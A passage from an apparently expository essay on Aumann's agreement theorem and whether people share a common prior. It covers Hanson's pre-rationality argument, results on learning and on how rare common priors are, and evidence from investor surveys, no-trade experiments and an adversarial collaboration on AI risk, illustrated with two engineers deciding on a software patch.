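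Two engineers would not exchange 250 probabilities over a patch, but two computer programs easily could. Working out each reply is harder. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate the ideal dialogue, but its running time grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an essay on the theorem, objects that people would have to know each other's information partitions exactly, and that one mistake in their deductions would invalidate all the later ones. It concludes that telling each other what they have seen would be much easier. That seems right for Ann and Ben. His 0.5 is useful to her only if she can work out the evidence behind it, but she can use the test result directly.

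## Is a common prior a reasonable assumption about people?

Suppose Ann and Ben have shown each other every test result and compared every experience they can put into words, but Ann still puts the chance of a fault at 0.1 and Ben puts it at 0.5. If people share a prior, either one of them knows something the other hasn't heard, or one of them has reasoned badly. The agreement and no-trade theorems can't show that people share a prior, because they assume it. Economists and philosophers have therefore looked elsewhere for reasons to accept the assumption.

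### Why tastes may differ and probabilities may not

Morris asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Aumann (1987) had asked and answered the same question eight years earlier in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

Aumann's answer was that utilities express tastes, and nobody can have an unbiased taste. Probabilities are different, since we criticize people for letting what they want affect what they expect. We also ask experts how likely something is, though it would be odd to ask them what our tastes should be. Ann can ask Ben why he puts the chance of a fault at 0.5, but if he puts the loss from a fault at 162, she can think him timid but cannot call him mistaken. Aumann concluded that the Harsanyi doctrine was right, and that equal information should lead to equal probabilities.

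This shows that some probabilities are better than others, but Aumann's theorem needs the stronger assumption that people share a common prior. Ben would be wrong to lower his estimate because he hopes to go home early. But two people who both avoid wishful thinking need not arrive at the same estimate, just as two honest judges need not pass the same sentence.

The answer also depends on what counts as information. The abstract of Aumann's paper allows a broad reading that includes experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. Ten years of watching patches fail is clearly information about patches, but Ann would learn nothing about the patch by hearing that Ben inherited a cautious temperament from a parent. If such a temperament counts as information, the common prior assumption can accommodate nearly any disagreement, but only by relabelling what most people would call a difference in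 priors as a difference in information. An AI could then no longer expect to resolve the disagreement by getting Ben to share what he "knows".

Another argument starts from betting. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the patch is faulty. Ann will sell one for any price above 0.1, and Ben will buy one for any price below 0.5. A stranger can buy from Ann at 0.2, sell to Ben at 0.4 and keep 0.2 whether or not the patch is faulty. Bayesians often argue that a single person is irrational if their probabilities expose them to a sure loss like this. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended the ban on sure losses from individuals to groups of players and found that it supported Aumann's position. Aumann had suggested adding a related axiom to Savage's theory, that people who dislike risk, have the same information and have common knowledge of each other's rationality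 will never bet against each other except to hedge.

But neither Ann nor Ben faces a sure loss alone. Ben paid 0.4 for a ticket that may pay 1, and Ann received 0.2 for one that may cost her nothing. Together, they are certain to lose 0.2. This is a serious objection if they are a couple with a joint bank account, or if an AI places bets for both of them, but a weak one if they keep their money separate.

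### Whether evidence permits only one opinion

In philosophy, the uniqueness thesis is the claim that a body of evidence permits only one rational opinion, and permissivism is the denial of that claim. If uniqueness holds for probabilities, rational people have a common prior, because if Ann and Ben had never learned anything, only one set of probabilities would be rational for either of them.

Harsanyi held something close to this. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, quotes his view that a situation can fix the probabilities a rational decision-maker may use, and lists simplicity and the Principle of Indifference among the criteria he proposed for finding them. The Principle of Indifference shows how hard it is to find them. Ben divides the possibilities into "sound" and "faulty" and gets a probability of one half for a fault. If he had divided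 them into "sound", "faulty in a minor way" and "faulty in a serious way", the same rule would have given him two thirds. A defender of uniqueness can answer that one correct prior may exist even though nobody knows how to find it. But then Ann and Ben can both believe in uniqueness and still be unable to establish which of them has the right number.

Roger White argued for uniqueness with a thought experiment. If Ann's evidence permits both 0.1 and 0.5, she could apparently just as well take a pill that gives her one of those opinions at random. That seems a terrible way to form a view about a patch. Permissivists reply that Ann already has standards for weighing evidence, and the pill may well leave her with an opinion that is worse by those standards than the one she has, even if she grants that Ben's standards are as reasonable as her own.

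Hédoin has a different objection, about events that depend on what people think. Whether the other engineers on the project will undo the patch next week, for example, depends on what they believe, including what they expect of each other. A set of criteria for choosing priors helps Ann predict what they will do only if she thinks they use the same criteria, and she cannot learn from the criteria whether they do. Hédoin concludes that rational priors about such events are unique only if everybody already agrees to use the criteria that make them unique.

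### Where a prior comes from

The permissivist reply works only if Ann can trust her own starting point over Ben's while granting that his is just as reasonable. The economist Robin Hanson argued that she can do this only if she believes something rather strange about how she got her starting point.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks each person to imagine a moment before they knew which prior they would get. At that moment Ann has a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities that covers both the state of the world and who ends up with which prior. Hanson's "pre-rationality" condition is that her prior must equal what her pre-prior says once she learns how the priors were handed out:

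pre-prior probability of a fault, given who got which prior = probability of a fault in the prior that Ann got

Suppose a coin toss gave Ann a prior of 0.1 that the patch is faulty and Ben a prior of 0.5, and the opposite result would have swapped them. The condition has to hold for both results, so Ann's pre-prior probability of a fault must be 0.1 given the actual toss and 0.5 given the opposite one. She then has to believe that the patch would have been five times as likely to be faulty if the coin had landed the other way, although the coin had nothing to do with the patch. If she finds that absurd, she cannot satisfy the condition unless the two priors are equal.

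Hanson thinks the usual sources of people's priors are like coin tosses in the respect that matters. If a tendency to optimism is partly genetic, two siblings get their genes from the same parents by the same random process, which is unaffected by whether optimism is warranted. The same seems true of attitudes that children copy from the adults around them. Someone who keeps an unusual prior must think that it came from a process that tracked the truth and that, given their own prior, other people's priors carry no further information about the truth. If Ben also thinks this about his own prior, he and Ann disagree about where their priors came from as well as about patches.

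Hanson's argument has force because it lets the two people's pre-priors differ and requires only that each person's own beliefs fit together. It also matches our intuitions about extreme cases. Someone who learns that their firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment on their brain should presumably give it up.

Still, Ann could reject the condition. To apply it, she would have to judge her prior from a standpoint she never occupied, using a pre-prior that must itself have come from somewhere. If she has to discard every starting point that might easily have been different, she may have nothing left to reason with. Accepting the condition also would not settle the chance of a fault, because Ann and Ben should then share a prior, but it could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson's later essay on the argument, presents the condition as a test of whether priors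 are rational, not as a method for finding them. An AI could use the test by asking Ben why his outlook should be a better guide to patches than Ann's. If he answers with something he has seen, he has turned part of his prior into evidence.

### Whether shared evidence brings people together

Perhaps differences in people's priors don't matter much, because experience eventually removes them. Savage observed that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it from informative evidence, so two people who see the same evidence should come to agree.

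Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether the AI agent that writes their patches is careless. Ann's prior probability that it is careless is 0.1, and Ben's is 0.5. A scanner flags 70 percent of a careless agent's patches and 30 percent of a careful agent's, and Ann and Ben both know this. Each flag multiplies the odds that the agent is careless by 7/3, and each clean result multiplies them by 3/7. If the scanner flags 14 of the first 20 patches, the six clean results cancel six of the flags, and the remaining eight multiply the odds by about 879. Ann's probability is now 0.99 and Ben's is 0.999. If they continue like this, their probabilities will soon be almost the same as if they had started with a common prior.

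David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. If two people agree about which events have no chance of happening, their predictions of future observations converge. This condition matters because no number of flags could have moved Ben if he had given carelessness a probability of zero.

However, people do not always disagree about predictions. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that two people can come to expect the same future evidence and still interpret it differently. In their example, a university president deciding on a promotion hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there make a stronger case for the candidate than three, but two thousand would make the president doubt what they had heard about the journal, so the amount of evidence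 can change how people interpret it.

Their main theorem is that agreement can fail even when people are almost certain how to read the evidence. In a simplified case, Ann is all but sure that a scanner flags 70 percent of a careless agent's patches and 30 percent of a careful agent's. Ben is all but sure that the figures are 80 and 20. Over thousands of patches from one agent, the rate settles at 70 percent. Ann concludes that the agent is careless. Ben had thought a 70 percent rate extremely unlikely in either case, with a chance of, say, one in a million if the agent is careless and two in a million if it is careful. He might think it likelier with a careful agent if he believes that a scanner that misses both of its expected rates is usually flagging harmless formatting. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these two chances, so Ben, who started at even odds, now puts the odds at two to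 one that the agent is careful.

Ann is now nearly certain that the agent is careless, while Ben gives it one chance in three, although both expect the scanner to flag 70 percent of future patches. More patches won't bring them closer. Greater initial confidence on Ben's part wouldn't either, because if his two small chances had been one and two in a billion, their ratio and the result would have been the same. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any model where everyone knows how to read the evidence, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about how to read it can produce this kind of lasting disagreement, even if the two people agree about which rates are likely.

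Only some small doubts have this effect. In one standard family of cases, agreement still holds if the probability people give to rates far from the one they expect falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the doubt is small enough, people who will eventually disagree can first come very close to agreement and stay there for a long time. Two overseers who agree after fifty patches may therefore still disagree after fifty thousand.

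Even when opinions eventually merge, their differences can matter before then. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris, 1995) models traders who are still learning how much an asset will pay. Each will pay more than their own estimate because they may be able to resell to someone more optimistic before the learning is complete, and reasonable priors can produce large price bubbles. Someone who has to approve a patch today also has to decide before they have finished learning.

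The learning argument works best for questions that people have faced many times, with evidence they interpret in the same way. Two engineers may well share a good estimate of how often the build fails, but no such history has brought together their views about a new kind of agent or a failure that has never happened.

### The missing earlier moment

All of these arguments assume that a person has, or could have had, a prior. Gul objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023) that the states in a model may be only a notation for present beliefs, in which case a prior over them is meaningless. The paper also considers taking the prior literally, as what people believed at some earlier stage. Then Ann and Ben must once have had beliefs about everything in the model, including their own future choices, and Bayesian theory gives no reason why those beliefs had to match.

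Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, Aumann models beliefs that change over time and assumes that people with the same information have the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule. He then proves that they must have a common prior. Nobody has to have lived through the stage at which they held it, because axioms often concern situations that never occur. That seems fair, within limits. For example, we found Ann's loss of 18 by asking which gamble she would consider as good as a sure thing, and she never had to take the gamble.

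The reply does not give a reason to accept the conclusion. Hédoin objects that requiring equal probabilities for equal information just restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept it. Aumann also doubted that people could openly hold different priors, and saw no evidence or even argument that they could. Hédoin finds this surprising, since people who bet on sports seem to have much the same information and still disagree. Bonanno and Nehring's restatement of the assumption in terms of present beliefs is a better answer to Gul, because it gives the assumption a meaning without an earlier stage. But it does not settle whether people's present beliefs have the required consistency.

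Hédoin suggests that people might have a common prior for a reason unrelated to Bayesian rationality. The economist Herbert Gintis described common priors as the product of a common culture. When people belong to one community and this is common knowledge among them, they may assess social events alike because they learned to do so in the same way. On this account, Ann and Ben might share a prior about how their own team behaves but not about much else, and two overseers from different countries or professions might share less. But Hédoin admits that knowing someone belongs to your community seems too little to guarantee such exact agreement.

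### The charge that free priors explain anything

Economists have a practical motive for keeping the assumption. Aumann showed what can happen without it in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Ann picks a row, Ben picks a column, and the table gives the amount that Ben then pays Ann:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
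| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

In this zero-sum game, Ann can guarantee herself at least 1 by playing Top, and Ben can limit his loss to 1 by playing Left. If they share a prior and commonly know that both are rational, they must play Top and Left. If their priors differ, they can both rationally choose something else. Ann may think she has a two-thirds chance of winning 9 from Ben and a one-third chance of losing 9 to him, while Ben thinks the odds favor him by the same amount. Each then expects to win 3 on average, but would expect only 2 after switching to Top or Left. Both are therefore acting rationally given their own beliefs, even though they cannot both come out ahead.

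Aumann complained that different priors hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse. Assuming a common prior also lets economists study differences in information on their own. The mathematician Ziv Hellman quotes Larry Samuelson's stronger objection that differing priors let a modeller produce virtually any outcome.

This is a good reason for a modeller to be careful, but it is not evidence that people share a prior. Freely chosen utilities can also explain almost anything, as Hédoin points out, and economists accept them. The argument also overstates how much differing priors can explain. If Ben starts with a 0.5 probability that the patch is faulty, then sees a test result that is nine times as likely if it is faulty as if it is not, his probability has to rise to 0.9. If he says 0.6 instead, his different prior does not explain it. *Common Knowledge and Disparate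 Priors* follows Morris in trying to show that definite results remain when people's priors differ.

### How much the assumption rules out

We can study mathematically how strong the common prior assumption is by asking how much of what people might believe about the world and about each other could have come from one prior.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have two possible states of mind, and all four combinations can occur. Describing their beliefs takes four numbers, one for each state of mind, giving the probability that a person in that state assigns to the other being in the first of their two states. A common prior assigns probabilities to the four combinations, and since these must add up to one, only three of them are free. The beliefs that fit a common prior therefore have no volume among all possible beliefs, like a surface inside a solid, so beliefs picked at random would miss them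 with probability one. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved that this is true of such models in general, and that the common prior's share of the dimensions shrinks towards zero as people are added. For ten people with two states of mind each, it takes 10,220 numbers to describe their beliefs and only 1,023 to describe a common prior.

Whether people's beliefs can be traced to a common prior also depends on how their information is structured. In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) hold the partitions fixed and vary the beliefs. In Aumann's four-state example, Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the state is 1, neither can rule out 2, so both have a view about how likely 1 is compared with 2. Unless those views happen to match, no common prior exists. If Ben instead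 learns whether the state is 1, in {2, 3}, or 4, then Ann's beliefs fix the odds between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and Ben's fix the odds between 2 and 3. These odds link the states in a single chain, so they can never contradict each other. For example, if Ann considers the states in each of her pairs equally likely and Ben thinks 3 is twice as likely as 2, a prior of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 fits them both.

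Hellman and Samet call the second kind of structure tight, meaning that dividing any cell further would add to what the two people commonly know. For two people and finitely many states, where every state can be reached from every other by moving within cells, a structure is tight exactly when the two partitions together have one more cell than there are states. Aumann's original example has four states and only four cells, so it is not tight, but the sharper test adds a fifth cell and makes it so. In a tight structure, every set of beliefs has a common prior. In any other structure, only a vanishingly small share of the possible sets of beliefs has one. Harsanyi's models, in which any state of mind of one person can occur with any of another's, are tight only when they are trivial. A common prior is therefore guaranteed only in rather special cases, such as one in which Ann and Ben never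 both have an opinion about the same pair of states.

Nyarko's result shows that people would not have a common prior by accident. Something would have to produce it, such as a shared history or a requirement of reason. The result does not show that a common prior is unreasonable, because rational beliefs can all belong to a very small set. For example, the probabilities that a person gives to a fault and to no fault should add up to one, even though the pairs that do so have no area among all pairs of numbers.

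A result by Barton Lipman seems at first to point the other way. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that different priors can be imitated by a common prior and different information, up to any finite level of beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Ben's prior for a fault is 2/3 and Ann's is 1/3, neither has any evidence, and all of this is common knowledge. They plainly have no common prior. But imagine instead eight equally likely cases, four with a faulty patch (F1 to F4) and four with a sound one (S1 to S4), and suppose that both people agree on this and receive private information as follows:

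| Ben learns that the case is | His probability of a fault | Ann learns that the case is | Her probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 or S1 | 2/3 | F1, S1 or S2 | 1/3 |
| F3, F4 or S2 | 2/3 | F2, S3 or S4 | 1/3 |
| S3 or S4 | 0 | F3 or F4 | 1 |

If the case is F1, Ben says 2/3 and Ann says 1/3, as before. Ben can work out that Ann's probability is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in each of the three cases he considers possible. Ann can likewise work out that his is 2/3. The imitation fails at the next level, because Ben is not sure that Ann knows his probability. He cannot rule out F2, and in F2 she could not rule out S3, where his probability would be 0. Doubling the number of cases makes the imitation hold for one more level. With 2,048 cases, it holds for ten levels.

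Lipman proved that adding possibilities to a finite model can always make a common prior fit, as long as the people's priors have the same support, meaning that no one rules out a state that another considers possible. This doesn't contradict Nyarko's result, because Nyarko keeps the list of possible states of mind fixed.

An AI could ask its overseer Ann what she thinks, what she thinks Ben thinks, what she thinks he thinks she thinks, and so on, but no finite set of answers can rule out a common prior unless she and Ben disagree about what is possible. The AI could learn more by watching them act on their beliefs. Suppose Ben offers to buy a ticket on a fault from Ann for 0.5, and they have to keep confirming the deal. With different priors, they would keep confirming it forever. In the eight-case version, however, the first confirmation rules out the cases in the bottom row and the second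 rules out F2 and S2. Only F1 and S1 then remain, so both people put the chance of a fault at one half and neither has any reason to go on. This test works only if they would take the bet solely because of their beliefs and the AI knows that.

### A description, a norm and a convention

The claim that people have a common prior can mean three things, and the arguments above do not all address the same one. As a description, it means that people's actual beliefs fit a single prior. As a norm, it means that fully rational people would share one. It can also be a convention that economists adopt because it constrains their models.

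Whether a common prior accurately describes people depends on what has shaped their beliefs. Learning from shared evidence could make the assumption roughly true for familiar questions, though the result of Acemoglu and colleagues limits how far this goes. Given Nyarko's theorem, anyone who claims that people's beliefs fit together as exactly as a common prior requires must defend that claim. Evidence from markets and experiments is also relevant to whether the description is accurate, but Hanson's argument is not, because people may fail to be pre-rational, just as they fail to follow Bayes' rule.

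Hanson's argument, the dispute over uniqueness, and Aumann's claim that equal information leaves no rational basis for different probabilities all concern the norm that people ought to share a prior. Hanson gives the best reason to take this norm seriously, since a person who keeps an unusual prior should explain why it deserves more trust than other people's. But the norm depends on a condition that a reasonable person can reject, and nobody has shown which prior everyone ought to share. The small size of the set of consistent beliefs has no bearing on the norm.

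The worry that models with unrestricted priors could explain anything supports the common prior only as a modelling convention, not as a description of people or a requirement on them. Morris's question is most awkward for the convention, because a modeller who wanted only discipline could have fixed everyone's utilities and let the probabilities vary. Gul's objection applies to all three readings, since a claim about priors has to mean something before it can be true, binding or useful. Restating the assumption in terms of present beliefs answers the objection for all three.

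An AI that works for Ann and Ben is justified in treating their remaining disagreement as undisclosed evidence only if they actually share a prior. Economic models assume a common prior by convention, which doesn't show that these two engineers have one. If the norm that people should share a prior is sound, the AI may ask both Ben and Ann why they trust their starting points, but it still may not count Ben's 0.5 as evidence when he has no answer.

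## What markets, experiments and structured debates show about human disagreement

Researchers can't observe priors directly, so they have to infer the sources of real disagreements from trades, bets and stated probabilities. Priors are only one influence on these. Trades also depend on what people need and like, bets on how well they reason, and stated probabilities on what they have learned.

### Investors who saw the same news

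People who share a prior have no reason to bet against each other, but much share trading requires no difference in beliefs. The amount of trading therefore doesn't refute a common prior by itself. Guarino, Huck and Larson (2008) distinguish people who trade on information from people with a private reason to trade, such as hedging a risk or rebalancing a portfolio. An engineer whose salary depends on the software industry may sell software shares to a dentist even if both expect the same return. Other trades are mistakes, as when a buyer forgets to ask why the seller wants to sell.

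A public event that moves people in opposite directions is more informative. After the 2016 US presidential election, likely Republican investors moved money into shares, while likely Democrats moved it into safer assets. Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues (2018), in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, conclude that people interpreted the same public information using different models of the world. To rule out other explanations, they controlled for investors' wealth, earlier investments, income and demographics. Their strictest comparison is between people who worked for the same employer in the same county at the same time, so the outlook for their firm or town probably doesn't explain why one bought shares and another sold.

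Different starting probabilities would not produce this pattern on their own. Suppose Ann gives good economic times a probability of 0.4 and Ben gives them 0.6, and both consider the election result twice as likely if good times are coming as if they are not. Ann's probability rises to 0.57 and Ben's to 0.75. For one to rise while the other falls, Ann and Ben have to disagree about whether the result makes good times more or less likely, like the two people who drew opposite conclusions from the same scanner. People with a common prior can also react in opposite directions if each knows something private that changes what the news means. For example, one may know that their firm depends on imports and the other that theirs depends on exports, though this is less plausible for two colleagues at the same firm.

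Republicans and Democrats may have spent years with different newspapers and different friends, though, so their models of the world may be partly posteriors. The finding also comes from a small share of investors who made big changes, and it is stronger among people who watch their portfolios closely or manage them without help. Some investors disagreed strongly enough to act, but most may not have. The controls also describe people as they were before the election. If the election result made some investors anxious, they may have sold without expecting lower returns, because they now wanted safety more, which would be a change in values.

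Asking investors what they expect avoids some of this guesswork. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed a large panel of wealthy private investors and matched their answers to records of their holdings, trades and logins. The investors' expectations differed widely and persistently, and demographic characteristics explained only a small part of who was optimistic or pessimistic. The answers were also consistent with one another, since people who expected higher returns tended to expect faster growth in companies' cash flows and to put a lower probability on a rare disaster.

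Lasting differences between investors' forecasts are unlikely to be random survey error. They also make it somewhat less plausible that people differ only in their information, because it is hard to see what an ordinary investor could privately know about the whole stock market for years. But the survey did not make these investors' forecasts common knowledge among them, so the agreement theorem does not imply that they should have converged. Someone who lost their savings in a crash may also have learned something that a person who only read about it did not.

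Portfolios turned out to be a poor guide to these beliefs. When the return that investors expect from shares rises by one percentage point, Giglio and colleagues found, the part of their portfolio that they hold in shares rises by only about 0.7 points. A standard textbook rule for dividing money between shares and a safe asset predicts a much stronger response:

part held in shares = expected return above the safe rate ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

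With ordinary values of 4 for risk aversion and 20 percent for yearly volatility, one extra point of expected return should raise an investor's holdings by 0.01 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or about 6 points. But two investors whose expected returns differ by ten points would typically differ by only about seven points in their holdings. An AI that used this rule to infer beliefs from portfolios would conclude that their expected returns differ by about one point. It would either underestimate the difference in beliefs this way or attribute it to a difference in risk aversion.

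The timing of trades also does not show when people change their minds. In the same data, changes in belief did not predict when investors traded. When investors did trade, those changes affected what they bought or sold and how much. An overseer who keeps approving patches may likewise have changed their view weeks ago.

### Bets between people with the same prior

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give participants a common prior by telling them all how the random numbers are drawn. If they still bet against each other, different priors about those numbers cannot be the reason.

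Suppose Ann owns an asset that pays the total of two fair dice. She sees one die, Ben sees the other, and he can buy the asset for 7 if both agree. An unseen die averages 3.5. If Ann sees a 1, 2 or 3, she expects a total of at most 6.5 and wants to sell. If Ben sees a 4, 5 or 6, he expects at least 7.5 and wants to buy. They trade in a quarter of all rounds.

But Ben has overlooked that if Ann sells only when her die shows 1, 2 or 3, it averages 2 when she is willing to sell, not 3.5. The asset is then worth 6 to him if he holds a 4, 7 if he holds a 5 and 8 if he holds a 6, so he should buy only with a 6. Ann can work this out too. If Ben buys only with a 6, the total is at least 7 whatever she holds, so she gains nothing by selling, and trade stops after two steps of reasoning.

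In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) studied bargaining between a buyer and a seller who owned an asset. Each had one private signal, and the two signals together determined the asset's value exactly. Carrillo and Palfrey proved that such traders should not trade, then ran the experiment. Subjects traded between 19 and 35 percent of the time, depending on how the signals determined the value and on the bargaining rules.

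A rate in this range is compatible with a lot of naivety, because even dice-game players who never think about each other's motives decline to trade three quarters of the time. Economists call such players "cursed", after the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner overpays because they did not consider why everyone else bid less. In their earlier working paper, Carrillo and Palfrey found that a model with cursed beliefs accounted for some but not all of the behaviour. In most cases buyers gained at the sellers' expense, whereas two equally cursed dice players would break even on average.

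The experiment controls what people believe about the asset, but not what they believe about each other. A perfectly rational Ben should buy with a 4 if he thinks Ann sells at random, because her die then averages 3.5 again. So some subjects may have reasoned well from a low opinion of the other player. Either way, a willingness to bet is poor evidence that two people started from different probabilities for the thing they are betting on. If Ann and Ben offer each other odds on a patch, an AI should first ask each of them why they think the other is willing to take the bet, because that may end the disagreement without new evidence about the patch.

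### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Trades and bets reflect both beliefs and tastes. Stated probabilities depend less on tastes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collected probabilities from 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The participants had every opportunity to share what they knew. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two experts on relevant subjects. The 11 "concerned" participants included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

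For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and met for one-on-one video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, which had little to do with the debate.

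Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups did not converge. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the skeptics' account of the concerned position largely matched the concerned group's own, and vice versa. Still, a few people complained that the other side had misread them, and someone can summarize an argument well without grasping why others find it convincing.

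The groups might instead have disagreed about what AI will do in the next few years. If so, their forecasts should move closer together when they assume that a particular near-term event has happened. Participants estimated the probability of several dozen events, nearly all to be settled by 2030, and the probability of a catastrophe if each event occurred. The most useful question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the answers of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose disagreement would shrink by a typical amount if they learned the answer to this question.

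| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap would widen if the abilities were found and narrow if they were not. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's estimates of the chance of finding them into a figure of about 22 percent. At that probability, the gap should shrink by about one point by 2030, or roughly 5 percent of the disagreement.

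Part of the reason this figure is so small is arithmetic. People who follow Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they could, they should have moved already. Yael's two conditional estimates, weighted by Yael's own chances, average out to the present one:

0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9

So Yael expects the gap to stay where it is. Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely and, using the same two estimates, expects Yael to come down to about 21 percent. All of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement over what the testers will find. A skeptic at 0.1 percent is even more constrained, and cannot consistently see more than a one in ten chance of ever rising to 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. We should therefore see small expected changes from confident people, whatever the source of their confidence.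 Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so near-term developments could explain more of the gap than any single question does.

On one question, new evidence would probably widen the disagreement. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's estimate would not change. The skeptics would give more weight to superforecasters changing their minds. Both groups treated other people's opinions as evidence, as the agreement theorem implies they should, but mainly the opinions of people whose reasoning they already trusted. This can make disagreement last even between people who share a prior.

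Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups started from different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence. The participants' arguments support this. Skeptics tended to reason that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to reason that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five such steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the skeptics' approach makes extinction about 3 percent likely and the concerned participants' approach makes it about 97 percent likely. Ben similarly got different answers from the Principle of Indifference by dividing the possibilities differently.

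These differences may not come entirely from priors. Superforecasters have spent years seeing which kinds of argument predict events, and safety researchers have spent years watching AI models improve. Neither group can pass on that experience in eight weeks. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group might rely on long theoretical arguments only because anyone predicting a break with precedent has to argue that way. In that case, the groups would differ in their views of AI, not in their general outlook on evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention personality, social incentives and motivated reasoning as possible causes, none of which fits neatly into the three sources.

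The study recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already kept their estimates below 1 percent in an earlier tournament, so we can't infer from it how often thoughtful people fail to converge. Scientists who work with their opponents appear to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. These are self-reports, but such scientists can often run a new experiment together, while the AI forecasters had to wait for new evidence.

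Some of the waiting is over, though for a related set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament in which the skeptics had taken part. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular benchmarks, and both groups underestimated its progress:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
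|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise about the pace of AI could produce all four results, so they are not independent. Together they favour the experts' outlook on AI progress by much less than the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying the ratios would give. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. A skeptic can therefore admit to having been wrong about the Olympiad and still see no reason to change a forecast about extinction.

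The two groups' values may have been closer than their probability estimates. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one skeptic wrote. Another participant thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. People who accept a risk only if it is below some threshold under 1 percent will choose the same precautions at 1 percent and at 25, just as Ann and the most cautious version of Ben would both reject a patch with an even chance of a fault. An AI advising these forecasters might find that they agree about what to do while their forecasts are still far apart.

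### Asking what people expect and what they want

A survey can measure beliefs and values side by side, which none of these studies sets out to do. For *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues asked private investors what return they expected over ten years from funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance grounds and, separately, why they might want to invest in them. They linked the answers to the investors' actual portfolios. Between mid-2021 and late 2022, the average investor expected these funds to trail the stock market by 1.4 percent a year.

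Over ten years, that would leave a buyer with about 13 percent less money than the market would have. Someone who expects this and buys anyway must want something besides the average return. Someone who buys because they expect the funds to beat the market needs no other motive and should sell if good evidence shows they won't. Both buyers could hold identical portfolios. A buyer who expects lower returns than the market may also have a reason that isn't ethical, such as hoping the funds will hold up well if climate change damages the rest of the economy. That reason combines a belief about risk with a wish for insurance. So the survey needs the question about motives as well as the one about returns, and its results depend on people knowing their motives and reporting them honestly.

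Disputes over public policy can be analysed in the same way. Two voters may both oppose a tax, one because they expect it to drive businesses abroad and the other because they would think it unfair even if every business stayed. A study of where businesses went should matter only to the first voter. Similarly, an AI can ask Ben whether he would still reject the patch if he were sure that the chance of a fault was only 0.1. If he would, his objection does not depend on his thinking a fault more likely than Ann does.

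## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

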